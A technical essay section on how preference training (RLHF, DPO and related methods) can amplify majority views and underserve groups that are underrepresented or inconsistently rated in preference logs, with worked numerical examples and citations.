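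Some evidence on demographics is more encouraging. The 2025 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues discusses an experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) in which demographic information improved predictions and rater IDs made them worse. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compares demographics with short descriptions of each rater's values, which a language model inferred from examples of that person's ratings. The descriptions were more informative in four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of questions from US opinion polls. Combining the two generally worked best.

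Most of these prediction studies asked people to judge a text, not to choose between two chatbot answers. Preferences between answers could correlate with demographics more or less strongly than toxicity judgments do.

### Do people agree with themselves?

Some disagreement between raters may not reflect settled preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines people in PRISM who rated the same answer more than once. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The paper counts a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. The rate of inconsistent pairs was 20% in the main analysis and 55% in a broader count in the appendix, so it depends heavily on which pairs are included.

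PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so for that dataset the researchers compared ratings of differently worded prompts with similar meanings. For three pairs that one of them judged equivalent, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

To see how inconsistency affects the overall labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and calculated for each rater:

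inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme ÷ variance expected from random sets of the same rater's scores

They then split the raters in half by consistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about half that, 6.6 points.

The researchers also simulated a small annotation project in which five raters vote on whether each prompt is harmful. Drawing all five from the more consistent half of raters changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing them from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper's headline figure, that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of labels, appears to be the sum of these two results.

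A reliable rater can also score high on this measure. Within the self-harm theme, a careful rater might rate a question about prevention very low and a request for methods very high, which produces a large variance, while a rater who finds everything about self-harm alarming has a small one. The measure may therefore favour people who react to the subject over people who read the details, which could partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

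Age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics were all poor predictors of inconsistency among the 97 PluriHarms raters in this analysis, so removing inconsistent raters would probably not have changed the demographic mix much. But with so few people, the analysis could easily miss a small group whose members would be removed more often. It also doesn't show how filtering would affect people rating answers in their second language, who might misread more of them.

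There is much stronger evidence that the filter would mostly remove people with more permissive views, because more inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). If those views are sincere, the filter makes the log less representative while seeming to improve its quality, and checking the remaining raters' demographics would not reveal this.

A better filter would check whether raters give the same answer when they see the exact same item again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5–8% of items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. Before removing anyone, a developer could compare the opinions of raters who fail this check with those of raters who pass. But repeats can't detect when raters interpret the question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may still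 answer consistently.

### When demographic labels are good enough

Demographic labels are more useful for estimating averages than for predicting what individuals want. In the example of long and short answers, suppose group A supplies 95% of the log but makes up only 70% of the people the model should serve, with B making up the rest in both cases. The log would show 59% of people preferring long answers, when the correct figure is 54%. Weighting by group corrects this estimate if the members of B in the log are typical of their group, even though guessing a person's preference from their group would be wrong for two people in five.

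The subject of the conversation probably matters too. The OpinionQA result suggests that demographics are more informative about political and social opinions than about most other judgments. In their 2023 paper, Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the text is about the groups themselves. For everyday conversations, developers have more reason to record age than ethnicity or politics, based on HUMAINE, although differences in topic may explain some of the age effect.

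Group labels are a poor basis for deciding which answer a particular person should get. If A and B are the same size, giving long answers to everyone in A and short answers to everyone in B would satisfy 60% of people, compared with 50% if everyone got the same style. A person's own ratings are usually a better guide. The 2025 experiments suggest that demographic attributes will often be little help to a developer who has no such ratings.

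Group labels can show that a group is worse off on average even when they predict individual preferences poorly. In PRISM's experiment with all-White samples, the researchers could see the loss to non-White participants only because they knew each participant's group.

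## What happens when a majority and a minority disagree?

When people disagree about which answer is better, preference training usually makes the model give the majority's choice far more often than the share of raters who prefer it. More data doesn't prevent this. To see the effect of disagreement alone, suppose the log contains unlimited pairs, so that chance has no effect.

### How 60% becomes 98%

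Suppose a fraction p of the raters in the log choose answer y₁ over y₂, and the rest choose y₂. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry model reproduces this fraction exactly:

σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) = p, so r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log( p/(1 − p) )

Putting this gap into the earlier formula for the best policy gives

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ] · ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give a shorter form of the same result for both RLHF and DPO. The optimal probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β), where p is the fraction of raters who prefer it.

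If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, a 60/40 split in preferences means odds of 1.5 to 1. With β = 1, the trained model keeps those odds and gives the majority's answer 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent, 1/β, is between 10 and 100.

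| Raters who prefer the answer | Model's share, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The exponent also magnifies errors in the log. In the earlier example of long and short answers, having too many raters from group A raised the apparent support for long answers from 54% to 59%. With β = 0.1, that five-point error raises the model's share of long answers from 83% to 97%.

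The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the model can give any probability to either answer. Real models are less flexible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a simple reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The formula also assumes that there are only two answers. To extend it to more, Slocum and colleagues require people's choices to follow the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. A population of groups with different tastes will often violate that assumption.

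Slocum and colleagues' remedy is to split the KL penalty into two terms. One, with weight α, rewards varied answers, and the other keeps the model close to its reference model. Setting α to 1 makes the model's answers proportional to the raters' preferences, apart from the reference model's influence. When the researchers trained Mistral 7B this way, its answers became more varied, but their quality fell at the highest values of α. The best results came from values between the standard one and 1.

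### Weak and strong preferences

Consider the tenant's question about rent again. Suppose that 80% of the tenants who ask it live in the US state where the short answer is correct. They prefer it to the longer answer by 1 unit of reward because it is quicker to read. The other 20% live elsewhere and prefer the longer answer by 6 units, because acting on the wrong notice period could cost them a lot of money. The chance that a randomly chosen tenant picks the short answer is

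0.8 · σ(1) + 0.2 · σ(−6) = 0.8 · 0.731 + 0.2 · 0.002 ≈ 0.585

so the short answer wins 58.5% of the comparisons. But its average advantage in reward is 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 6 = −0.4, so the longer answer is better on average. With β = 0.1 and an even reference model, the trained model gives the short answer 97% of the time.

The minority's strong preference has little effect because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone who prefers the longer answer by 2 units chooses it 88% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 6 units chooses it 99.8% of the time. Raising these tenants' preference from 6 units to 100 would lower the short answer's share of the choices only from 58.53% to 58.48%.

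The next table varies the minority's share of the log while keeping the strength of everyone's preferences the same.

| Tenants from elsewhere | Short answer's average advantage | Choices for the short answer | Model's share of short answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.65 | 69.5% | 99.97% |
| 20% | −0.40 | 58.5% | 97% |
| 30% | −1.10 | 51.2% | 62% |
| 35% | −1.45 | 47.6% | 28% |

The longer answer is better on average once tenants from elsewhere make up more than 14% of the total, but the trained model doesn't favour it until they make up about 32% of the raters. If they are 30% of the people the model should serve but only 5% of the log, correcting their share to 30% would make a large difference, but the model would still give the short answer most of the time.

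No analysis of the pooled choices could reveal the problem, because the short answer would also win 58.5% of comparisons if every tenant preferred it by about 0.34 units, and then it would be the better choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, any method without information about what influenced each choice will fail to rank answers by their average reward for some populations. Asking each person for more than one comparison can help. Halpern and colleagues report that two per person are enough to identify the different types of rater under some conditions.

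Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an example in which the data omit preference strength and overrepresent one group. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most students a little time, but some low-income students miss information they need to pay for college.

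However, giving strong preferences their full weight could let the people with the most extreme views decide, as the same paper acknowledges. It would also require a developer to assume that a unit of reward means the same for everyone. Choices between answers can't establish this, even if each person makes thousands of them.

### Borda count and the choice of competitors

When there are three or more answers, the winner can depend on which answers people compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's choices ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda score, B(y), is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random competing answer.

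Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If an answer won more often in the log than the fitted rewards predict, raising its reward slightly would reduce the loss, and the reverse if it won less often. At the minimum, therefore, the actual and predicted rates must match for every answer:

B(y) = average over competitors z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The proof assumes that every answer can have its own reward and that both answers in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution.

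Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the rule with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Counting each person's choice in each pair gives these results:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Blue against red | Blue wins 3–2 |
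| Blue against green | Blue wins 3–2 |
| Red against green | Red wins 5–0 |

Red has 7 wins, blue has 6 and green has 2. A majority puts blue first, so blue beats each of the other colours, but red gets the highest reward. If all three pairs are equally common, red's fitted reward is about 0.3 above blue's. With β = 0.1 and an even reference model, the trained model answers "red" about 95% of the time.

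Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a failure because they think a model should follow a clear majority. But there is a case for red, since everyone ranks it first or second, whereas two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, although this can also reward bland answers. In this example, Borda count even favours the minority, whose first choice is red.

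Red wins because it easily beats green, and that reason is harder to defend. Without green in the log, blue would beat red 3–2, and the trained model would answer "blue" 98% of the time. Green is nobody's first choice, and adding it changed nobody's preference between red and blue. If red and blue appear equally often, red wins only when green appears more than half as often as either of them.

The logging policy can change which answer wins even if the raters stay the same. A language model often writes the same answer many times in different words, and each version is one more answer that the others are compared with. Halpern and colleagues discuss a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The correction needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and a developer who chooses a poor measure could treat two different opinions as the same answer.

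Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If blue's three supporters pretended to prefer green to red, red's total would fall to 4 wins and green's would rise to 5. Blue would then win with 6. Users who understood this could click strategically to influence a model, but they would need to know which other answers were likely to appear.

Some developers change the voting rule before training. They collect several ratings of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, so a 60/40 split is logged as unanimous. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Blue would win both of its contests and come first, but the log would contain no sign that two people in five disagreed.

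### How much average utility can be lost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility can be lost when a method learns only from people's choices. They assume each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the highest achievable average utility.

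The bounds depend on s, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. A person with utilities u₁ and u₂ for two answers picks the first with probability σ( s · (u₁ − u₂) ). Gölz and colleagues write β instead of s, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The table below gives the approximate bounds for large s.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
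|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least s/2 | at least s/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | s/2 | s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least s, at most s²/4 | can grow exponentially with s |

If people choose an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, s is about 4.6. The exact formula gives a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning, so its model achieves at least 43% of the best possible average. For RLHF and DPO without a KL limit, the upper bound on distortion is about 5.5, so their models are guaranteed to achieve only 18% of that average.

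Even the best method loses some average utility because populations with different preferences can produce identical logs. Suppose 19% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 81% give the special answer 0 and all the others 0.1. With s = 4.6, every comparison comes out at almost exactly 50/50, so the log can't be used to identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

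RLHF can do much worse under a KL limit, and here the loser may be the majority. A smaller version of the proof's example has three answers and the same value of s:

| Answer | Utility for 96% of people | Utility for 4% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

Suppose nearly all the logged comparisons involve c, which almost always wins. Answer b beats c 4.9% of the time, because of the minority, and a beats c only 4.6% of the time, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the reference model hardly ever writes c, the KL limit prevents the trained model from writing it much more often. The trained model must then write mostly a or b, and training favors b, although the average utility of a is five times higher.

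This example relies on a large mismatch between the answers in the log and those the reference model tends to write. Answer c has to appear more than a hundred times as often as either of the others. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether distortion is also exponential when the pairs come from the reference model itself, as they often do in practice. But when a developer pairs answers less randomly, the distortion of RLHF can have no upper limit.

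Nash learning looks for a model whose answers would win at least half of the comparisons, on average, against those of any other model within the KL limit. It does this without a single reward. For the five people choosing colours, the model would answer "blue". If three answers beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the model would choose among them at random.

Nash learning offers a minority no special protection. With a 60/40 split and no KL limit, it always gives the majority's answer. It would also give tenants the short answer, since that wins 58.5% of the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that a high average is not enough to serve a varied population well.

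In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to each of several groups, which may overlap, by letting the model give different groups different answers. They tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires data on each user's groups, both in training and in use. The experiment also had only four fixed options, whereas a chatbot can write any number of answers.

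### The reference model's own preferences

So far, the reference model has mostly been neutral between two answers. Real reference models rarely are, and the formula for the trained model's odds multiplies the raters' preferences by the reference model's. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that this distorts the result even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. This problem is separate from the difficulty of fitting one reward to a diverse population, for which the MaxMin-RLHF paper gives an impossibility result.

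Suppose the reference model gives the short answer 99% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer the longer one. The trained model then gives the longer answer only 1.5% of the time with β = 1, and 37% of the time with β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for cases where a model almost completely ignores a minority's preference. This example shows that a model can ignore a majority's preference in the same way.

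Raising β makes the model exaggerate the raters' majority preference less, but it also keeps the model closer to the reference model's existing preferences. Lowering β has the opposite effects, so changing β cannot solve both problems.

To look for evidence of collapse, Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each of many prompts with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, then compared the answers' probabilities. The reference models usually made one answer far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length explains part of this, since a text's probability is the product of one factor for each word or part of a word, and longer texts have more factors.

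A large gap in probability between two particular texts is weak evidence that the models suppress opinions. The same view can be worded in many ways, and each exact wording is very improbable. A model could express two views equally often even if one particular text expressing the first were a million times more probable than one expressing the second. To establish that a model suppresses a view, researchers would need to sample many answers and count how often each view appears.

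Xiao and colleagues also tested a different penalty, which rewards variety among plausible answers instead of closeness to the reference model. It reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But if the log is skewed, the reward model will be too, and matching it more closely won't correct the skew.

### When should the majority win?

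Majority rule is easiest to defend when the disagreement is mostly error. If 60% of raters choose the correct notice period and 40% misread the question, a model that gave the wrong period 40% of the time would be worse for everyone. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in Anthropic's early preference data, and researchers believe much of that disagreement is random noise. Slocum and colleagues suggest this noise may be why answers got worse when their method came close to reproducing the raters' preferences in proportion.

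Following the majority can also be reasonable when people really disagree, everyone must receive answers from the same model, and the preferences on each side are about equally strong. With a 60/40 split, always giving the majority's answer satisfies 60% of people, while giving each answer in proportion to its support satisfies only 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ranking answers by pooled choices agrees with ranking them by average utility if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. The tenant example breaks this condition because a minority has an unusually large stake in one answer.

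Proportional answers may still be preferable for opinions. Someone who asks a chatbot many political questions might want to see more than the most popular view, and the minority would sometimes see its own view represented. Neither rule works well for the tenants. They disagree because they live in different places, so the model should find out where each one lives before giving a number of days.

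None of these defences applies if the majority exists only in the log. Suppose that 55% of group A and 20% of group B prefer an answer arguing against rent caps. If A supplies 95% of the log, that answer wins 53% of the comparisons. But if A makes up only 70% of the people the model should serve, only 44.5% of those people prefer that answer, and the majority prefers the other one. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the trained model argues against rent caps 79% of the time, compared with 10% if the log were representative.

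## What happens when a group has too little data?

A group can get worse answers even if its members want exactly what everyone else wants. The model learns what people like from logged ratings, and a small group may have too few ratings to justify changing the model's behavior, or none for the answers the trained model will write. Even with unlimited data, a model that can't fit everything in the log may fit common comparisons at the expense of rare ones.

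### When caution favours the old answer

In offline reinforcement learning, some options appear only rarely in the logged data. A system that picks the option with the best record will often pick one that did well by chance in a few trials, and it can't try the option again to check. The usual remedy is *pessimism*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes ranking options by a *lower confidence bound*, which is an option's estimated value minus an allowance for uncertainty.

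Suppose a chatbot has an old way of answering a question, which satisfies 60% of people, and a new way, which satisfies 70%. These rates are the same in groups A and B. The log has 9,500 rows from A and 500 from B, and each row records which answer somebody got and whether it satisfied them. In both groups, only 4% of people got the new answer. With an allowance of two standard errors, the lower bound is

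p̂ − 2 · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

where n is the number of people who got the answer and p̂ is the share of them it satisfied. If the observed rates happen to equal the true ones, the calculation gives:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who got the new answer | 380 | 20 |
| Lower bound for the new answer | 70% − 4.7 = 65.3% | 70% − 20.5 = 49.5% |
| Lower bound for the old answer | 60% − 1.0 = 59.0% | 60% − 4.5 = 55.5% |
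| Choice | New | Old |

B keeps the old answer, although the new one would satisfy ten more people in every hundred. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this drawback of pessimistic methods, which avoid options with little data even if their true value is high.

Over many random logs of this size, the cautious rule would choose the new answer for B about a third of the time. A rule that picks the answer with the higher observed rate would choose it 83% of the time, so B would be better off without the caution.

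That changes if the log contains many rare answers and most of them are bad. Suppose ten new answers were each shown to 20 people in B, with a 50% chance of satisfying each person. There is a 76% chance that at least one would satisfy 13 or more of its 20 people and so look better than the old answer. Choosing by the lower bound would lead to that mistake only about 19% of the time. However, *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) discusses a proof that pessimism is one of many equally good rules by the usual worst-case standard.

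At the same rates, B would need about 1,300 rows for the cautious rule to choose the new answer. The developer could instead keep B at 500 rows and show the new answer to 8% of people rather than 4%. It could also pool the two groups. They like the same things in this example, so the new answer would then win easily for everyone. But the developer can't establish that from 20 ratings, and if B's tastes differed from A's, pooling could give B the wrong answer. SharedRep-RLHF is a compromise that shares some of what it learns between groups.

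Comparing answers in pairs spreads the data even more thinly. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the DPO loss so that each pair of answers is weighted by the product of their sampling rates. Two answers that each make up 4% of the logging policy's output are therefore compared with each other in about 0.3% of rows, which is about 30 of A's 9,500 rows but only one or two of B's 500.

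Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, adapt pessimism to preference pairs by subtracting a penalty from the fitted reward:

cautious reward = r̂(x, y) − c · Γ(x, y)

Here c sets the strength of the penalty and Γ measures uncertainty. The analysis describes each answer by a list of numerical features and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Γ is large when an answer differs from the reference model's typical answers in ways that the two answers in a logged pair rarely differ. For example, if few pairs contrast standard English with B's dialect, answers in the dialect get a large penalty, however much B's members would like them.

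One version of this method guarantees that, with high probability, the trained model will do at least as well as the reference model on average over all prompts, no matter how poor the coverage. Because this is an average, B's answers could get worse even when the guarantee holds.

### Answers missing from the log

Ordinary DPO and RLHF subtract no penalty for uncertainty. They do penalise distance from the reference model, but Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, suspect that this is too weak a substitute. They compare the two methods according to how well the log covers the answers a model might give, assuming that the logged answers come from the reference model. *Global coverage* means that there is some number C for which

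π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every possible model π, prompt x and answer y

DPO provably can't guarantee good performance without this condition. RLHF with fresh answers needs only *partial coverage*, which limits the ratio for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

The proof uses three possible answers, of which the reference model never writes the third. The log therefore never contains it. Suppose the ideal model would write the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between these two probabilities, so it is exactly the same for all three of these models:

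| | First answer | Second answer | Unlogged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Second model | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Third model | 3% | 1% | 96% |

Song and colleagues make their result harder to prove by assuming that DPO also gets the reward of each logged answer almost right. This rules out the third model, but some probability can still shift to the unlogged answer. If the implied reward of each logged answer is too low by 0.01 and β is 0.1, the model writes the unlogged answer about 10% of the time (1 − e^(−0.1)). Its KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, which gives it the worst possible score.

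The infinite score is an artefact, because real language models give every text at least a tiny probability. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example without zero probabilities. The reference model writes answers a, b and c with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and c is the worst. The log contains one pair, in which a beat b. DPO's loss is lowest when the model never writes b, whatever the split between a and c, so a model that gave the worst answer half the time would fit the log perfectly. Even a large log may contain only one pair for an unusual kind of question.

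RLHF avoids this failure by measuring the KL penalty on answers the model currently generates, which penalizes drift towards c. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. This limit can be loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20, and a typical answer could then be about 485 million times as likely as under the reference model. Partial coverage can therefore be a demanding condition too.

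Global coverage is impractical for whole texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 words and word parts gives 10^500 possible texts of 100 items each. At least one must have a probability of 10^−500 or less, so C must be at least 10^500. A guarantee that weakens as C grows would then be useless.

DPO often works anyway, probably because models apply what they learn about some answers to similar ones. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 answers described by 16 features and a log comparing only 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best answer more likely, even though the log didn't include it. In a second simulation, the answers had no shared features, so comparing two answers gave no information about the others. DPO then made the unlogged answers more likely on average, with no evidence that they were good.

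This suggests that a rare dialect is a smaller problem if the model treats it as a variant of a common one. A model that learned from standard English prompts to ask where a tenant lives could also do so when the prompt is in the dialect. But it could not learn from those prompts what the dialect's speakers in particular prefer, such as whether they want replies in the dialect.

### Prompts missing from the log

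Liu, Lu and colleagues also consider what happens when people ask different questions from those in the log. For their own training method, they prove that the expected loss of reward, compared with the best possible model, is at most proportional to

C_prompt / √N

where N is the number of logged pairs and C_prompt is the largest ratio between a prompt's probability among the people served and its probability in the log. If A and B ask entirely different questions, B supplies 5% of the log and 30% of the people served are in B, the ratio is 0.30/0.05 = 6. For B's questions alone it is 20. Keeping the same bound as for a perfectly matched log would then take 36 or 400 times as many pairs.

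These numbers probably exaggerate the problem, because the bound describes the worst case and a log 20 times as large would already contain as many pairs from B as the original did in total. But if a dialect never appears in the log, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

The researchers checked whether their training prompts covered those in two benchmarks by turning each prompt into 1,536 numbers, reducing these to two and looking for overlap on a plot. Such overlap is weak evidence of coverage, since prompts in a rare dialect could differ from the rest in ways the two numbers don't capture.

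New feedback on the current model's answers would help more than adding to the existing log. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), halving the error of offline DPO takes about four times as many preference pairs. When raters judge the latest model's answers in each round of training, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required. Both approaches need a minimum number of pairs before they learn anything, and that minimum is higher when coverage is poor, so a few new ratings from a very small group may achieve little.

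Song and colleagues propose a cheaper change, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which needs no new ratings. It keeps the DPO loss on the log and adds a KL penalty measured on the model's own fresh answers:

L_HyPO = L_DPO + λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The researchers generated these answers to prompts from the log. A developer could also use unrated prompts from an underrepresented group. This would discourage the model from drifting on that group's questions, but it wouldn't teach the model what the group prefers.

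### A limited model and rare comparisons

Even with unlimited data, DPO has to compromise when a model can't express the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues derive that compromise from the loss. For a given pair of answers, let p* be the true chance that the first one wins and p_r the chance implied by a reward r. The average DPO loss on this pair is

KL( p* ‖ p_r ) + entropy of p*

The entropy measures how unpredictable the raters' choices are, and nothing the model learns can change it. Minimising the loss over the whole log therefore means finding the reward that minimises

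Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL( p* ‖ p_r )

among the rewards the model can express, where n is the number of times the log compares answers y and y′ to prompt x. Geometrically, DPO *projects* the true reward onto this set by picking the nearest member, and the counts determine what "nearest" means. If the set doesn't contain the true reward, training accepts large errors on rare comparisons to reduce small errors on common ones.

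In their three-answer example, the true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. With β = 1, the first answer's implied reward is higher than the third's by θ and the second's by 2θ. If the logged data contain only comparisons of the first and third answers, whose true gap is 1, the best fit is θ = 1. The model then implies that the first answer is better than the second by 2, when it is worse by 1.

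A few comparisons of the other kinds aren't enough to prevent this:

| Log | First answer (reward 2) | Second answer (reward 3) | Third answer (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| All three pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| 90% first against third, 5% each for the others | 54% | 16% | 30% | 1.87 |

Training on the unbalanced log halves the probability of the best answer and lowers the average reward. The reversal begins once comparisons between the first and third answers make up about 65% of the log, if the other two kinds of comparison are equally common. A smaller β makes the reversal more extreme, and at β = 0.1 the model trained on this log gives the first answer more than 99% of the time.

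Limited capacity can also make a model treat unrelated questions alike. Suppose everyone agrees that short answers are better for A's questions and long answers are better for B's, each by 1 unit of reward. A model that could learn only one preference about length would fit a log split 95/5 between A and B by predicting that short answers win 71% of the time. The correct figure is 73% for A's questions and 27% for B's. B is served as badly as if A had outvoted it, even though the two groups agree on which answers are better.

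The three-answer example satisfies global coverage because the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, so no model can make any of them more than three times as likely. DPO still fails, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO to find the best model. Song and colleagues prove that it is sufficient if DPO has learned the rewards of the logged answers accurately, which a model this limited can't do.

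Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of every logged answer. These numbers can absorb the part of the true reward that the model can't represent, so training doesn't distort the model to fit that part. A constraint keeps them from absorbing what the model can learn. When β is large, AuxDPO produces a model provably close to the one RLHF would produce with an accurate reward.

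RLHF also has to compromise if the model is limited, and the compromise depends on how often each prompt occurs. AuxDPO would therefore correct the three-answer example but not the length example, where B's questions are only 5% of the total.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of error. More data would reduce errors due to chance, and a larger model would reduce errors due to limited capacity. Neither would fix the errors that arise when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, for example, if one answer beats a second 73% of the time and the second beats a third 73% of the time, the first must beat the third 88% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, no single reward fits all three percentages. A developer who finds that a small group gets poor answers would want to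 know which kind of error is responsible before paying for more data or a larger model.

### Evidence from language models

The proofs concern simplified models, with a few answers, fixed features or a large β. Experiments on language models have tested the proposed remedies, but they didn't vary a group's share of the log while keeping its preferences the same. That would be the most direct test of whether having too little data harms the group.

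The results below include Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), from Liu, Lu and colleagues. RPO adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards the model for generating the logged preferred answers.

| Method | Test | DPO | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO | Summaries of Reddit posts, win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| HyPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| RPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, first model, win rate | 21.2% | 23.3% |
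| RPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, second model, win rate | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| AuxDPO | MMLU-Pro exam questions, accuracy | 27.1% | 39.3% |

GPT-4 models judged the win rates, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length. HyPO's results fit the theory fairly well. In the summary experiment, its KL divergence from the reference model also fell from 69 to 49, as expected if DPO had been drifting towards answers outside the log. HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning, so coverage may not explain the whole difference between online and offline methods. The evidence for RPO is weaker. It beat DPO 56% of the time with one model and 54% with the other, but each comparison used 150 prompts, so both results could easily be due to chance.

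AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was especially clear when the researchers trained only a small part of the model. This supports the idea that limited capacity is part of DPO's problem, but it doesn't show that unbalanced counts also contribute.

Another measurement suggests that DPO and RLHF often have different aims in practice. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that an assumption needed for the two to be equivalent failed for 45.5% of preference pairs with Llama 3 8B and a β of 0.1. The reference model often favoured the rejected answer too strongly for the reward to overcome. Differences in length may explain some of these gaps, as in Xiao and colleagues' measurements. The figure covers all pairs together, so it doesn't show whether the assumption fails more often for prompts from underrepresented groups.

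The AuxDPO paper's breakdown by subject shows how an average can hide losses. After training on general preference data, DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 25.4% to 27.1%. But accuracy fell in five of the ten subjects listed, including law, where it dropped from 27.3% to 23.6%. Training with AuxDPO instead raised law accuracy to 34.5%. A shortage of comparisons in those five subjects might explain DPO's losses, but the paper doesn't report how many of the training pairs concerned law.

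## Which users are measurably served worse after preference training?

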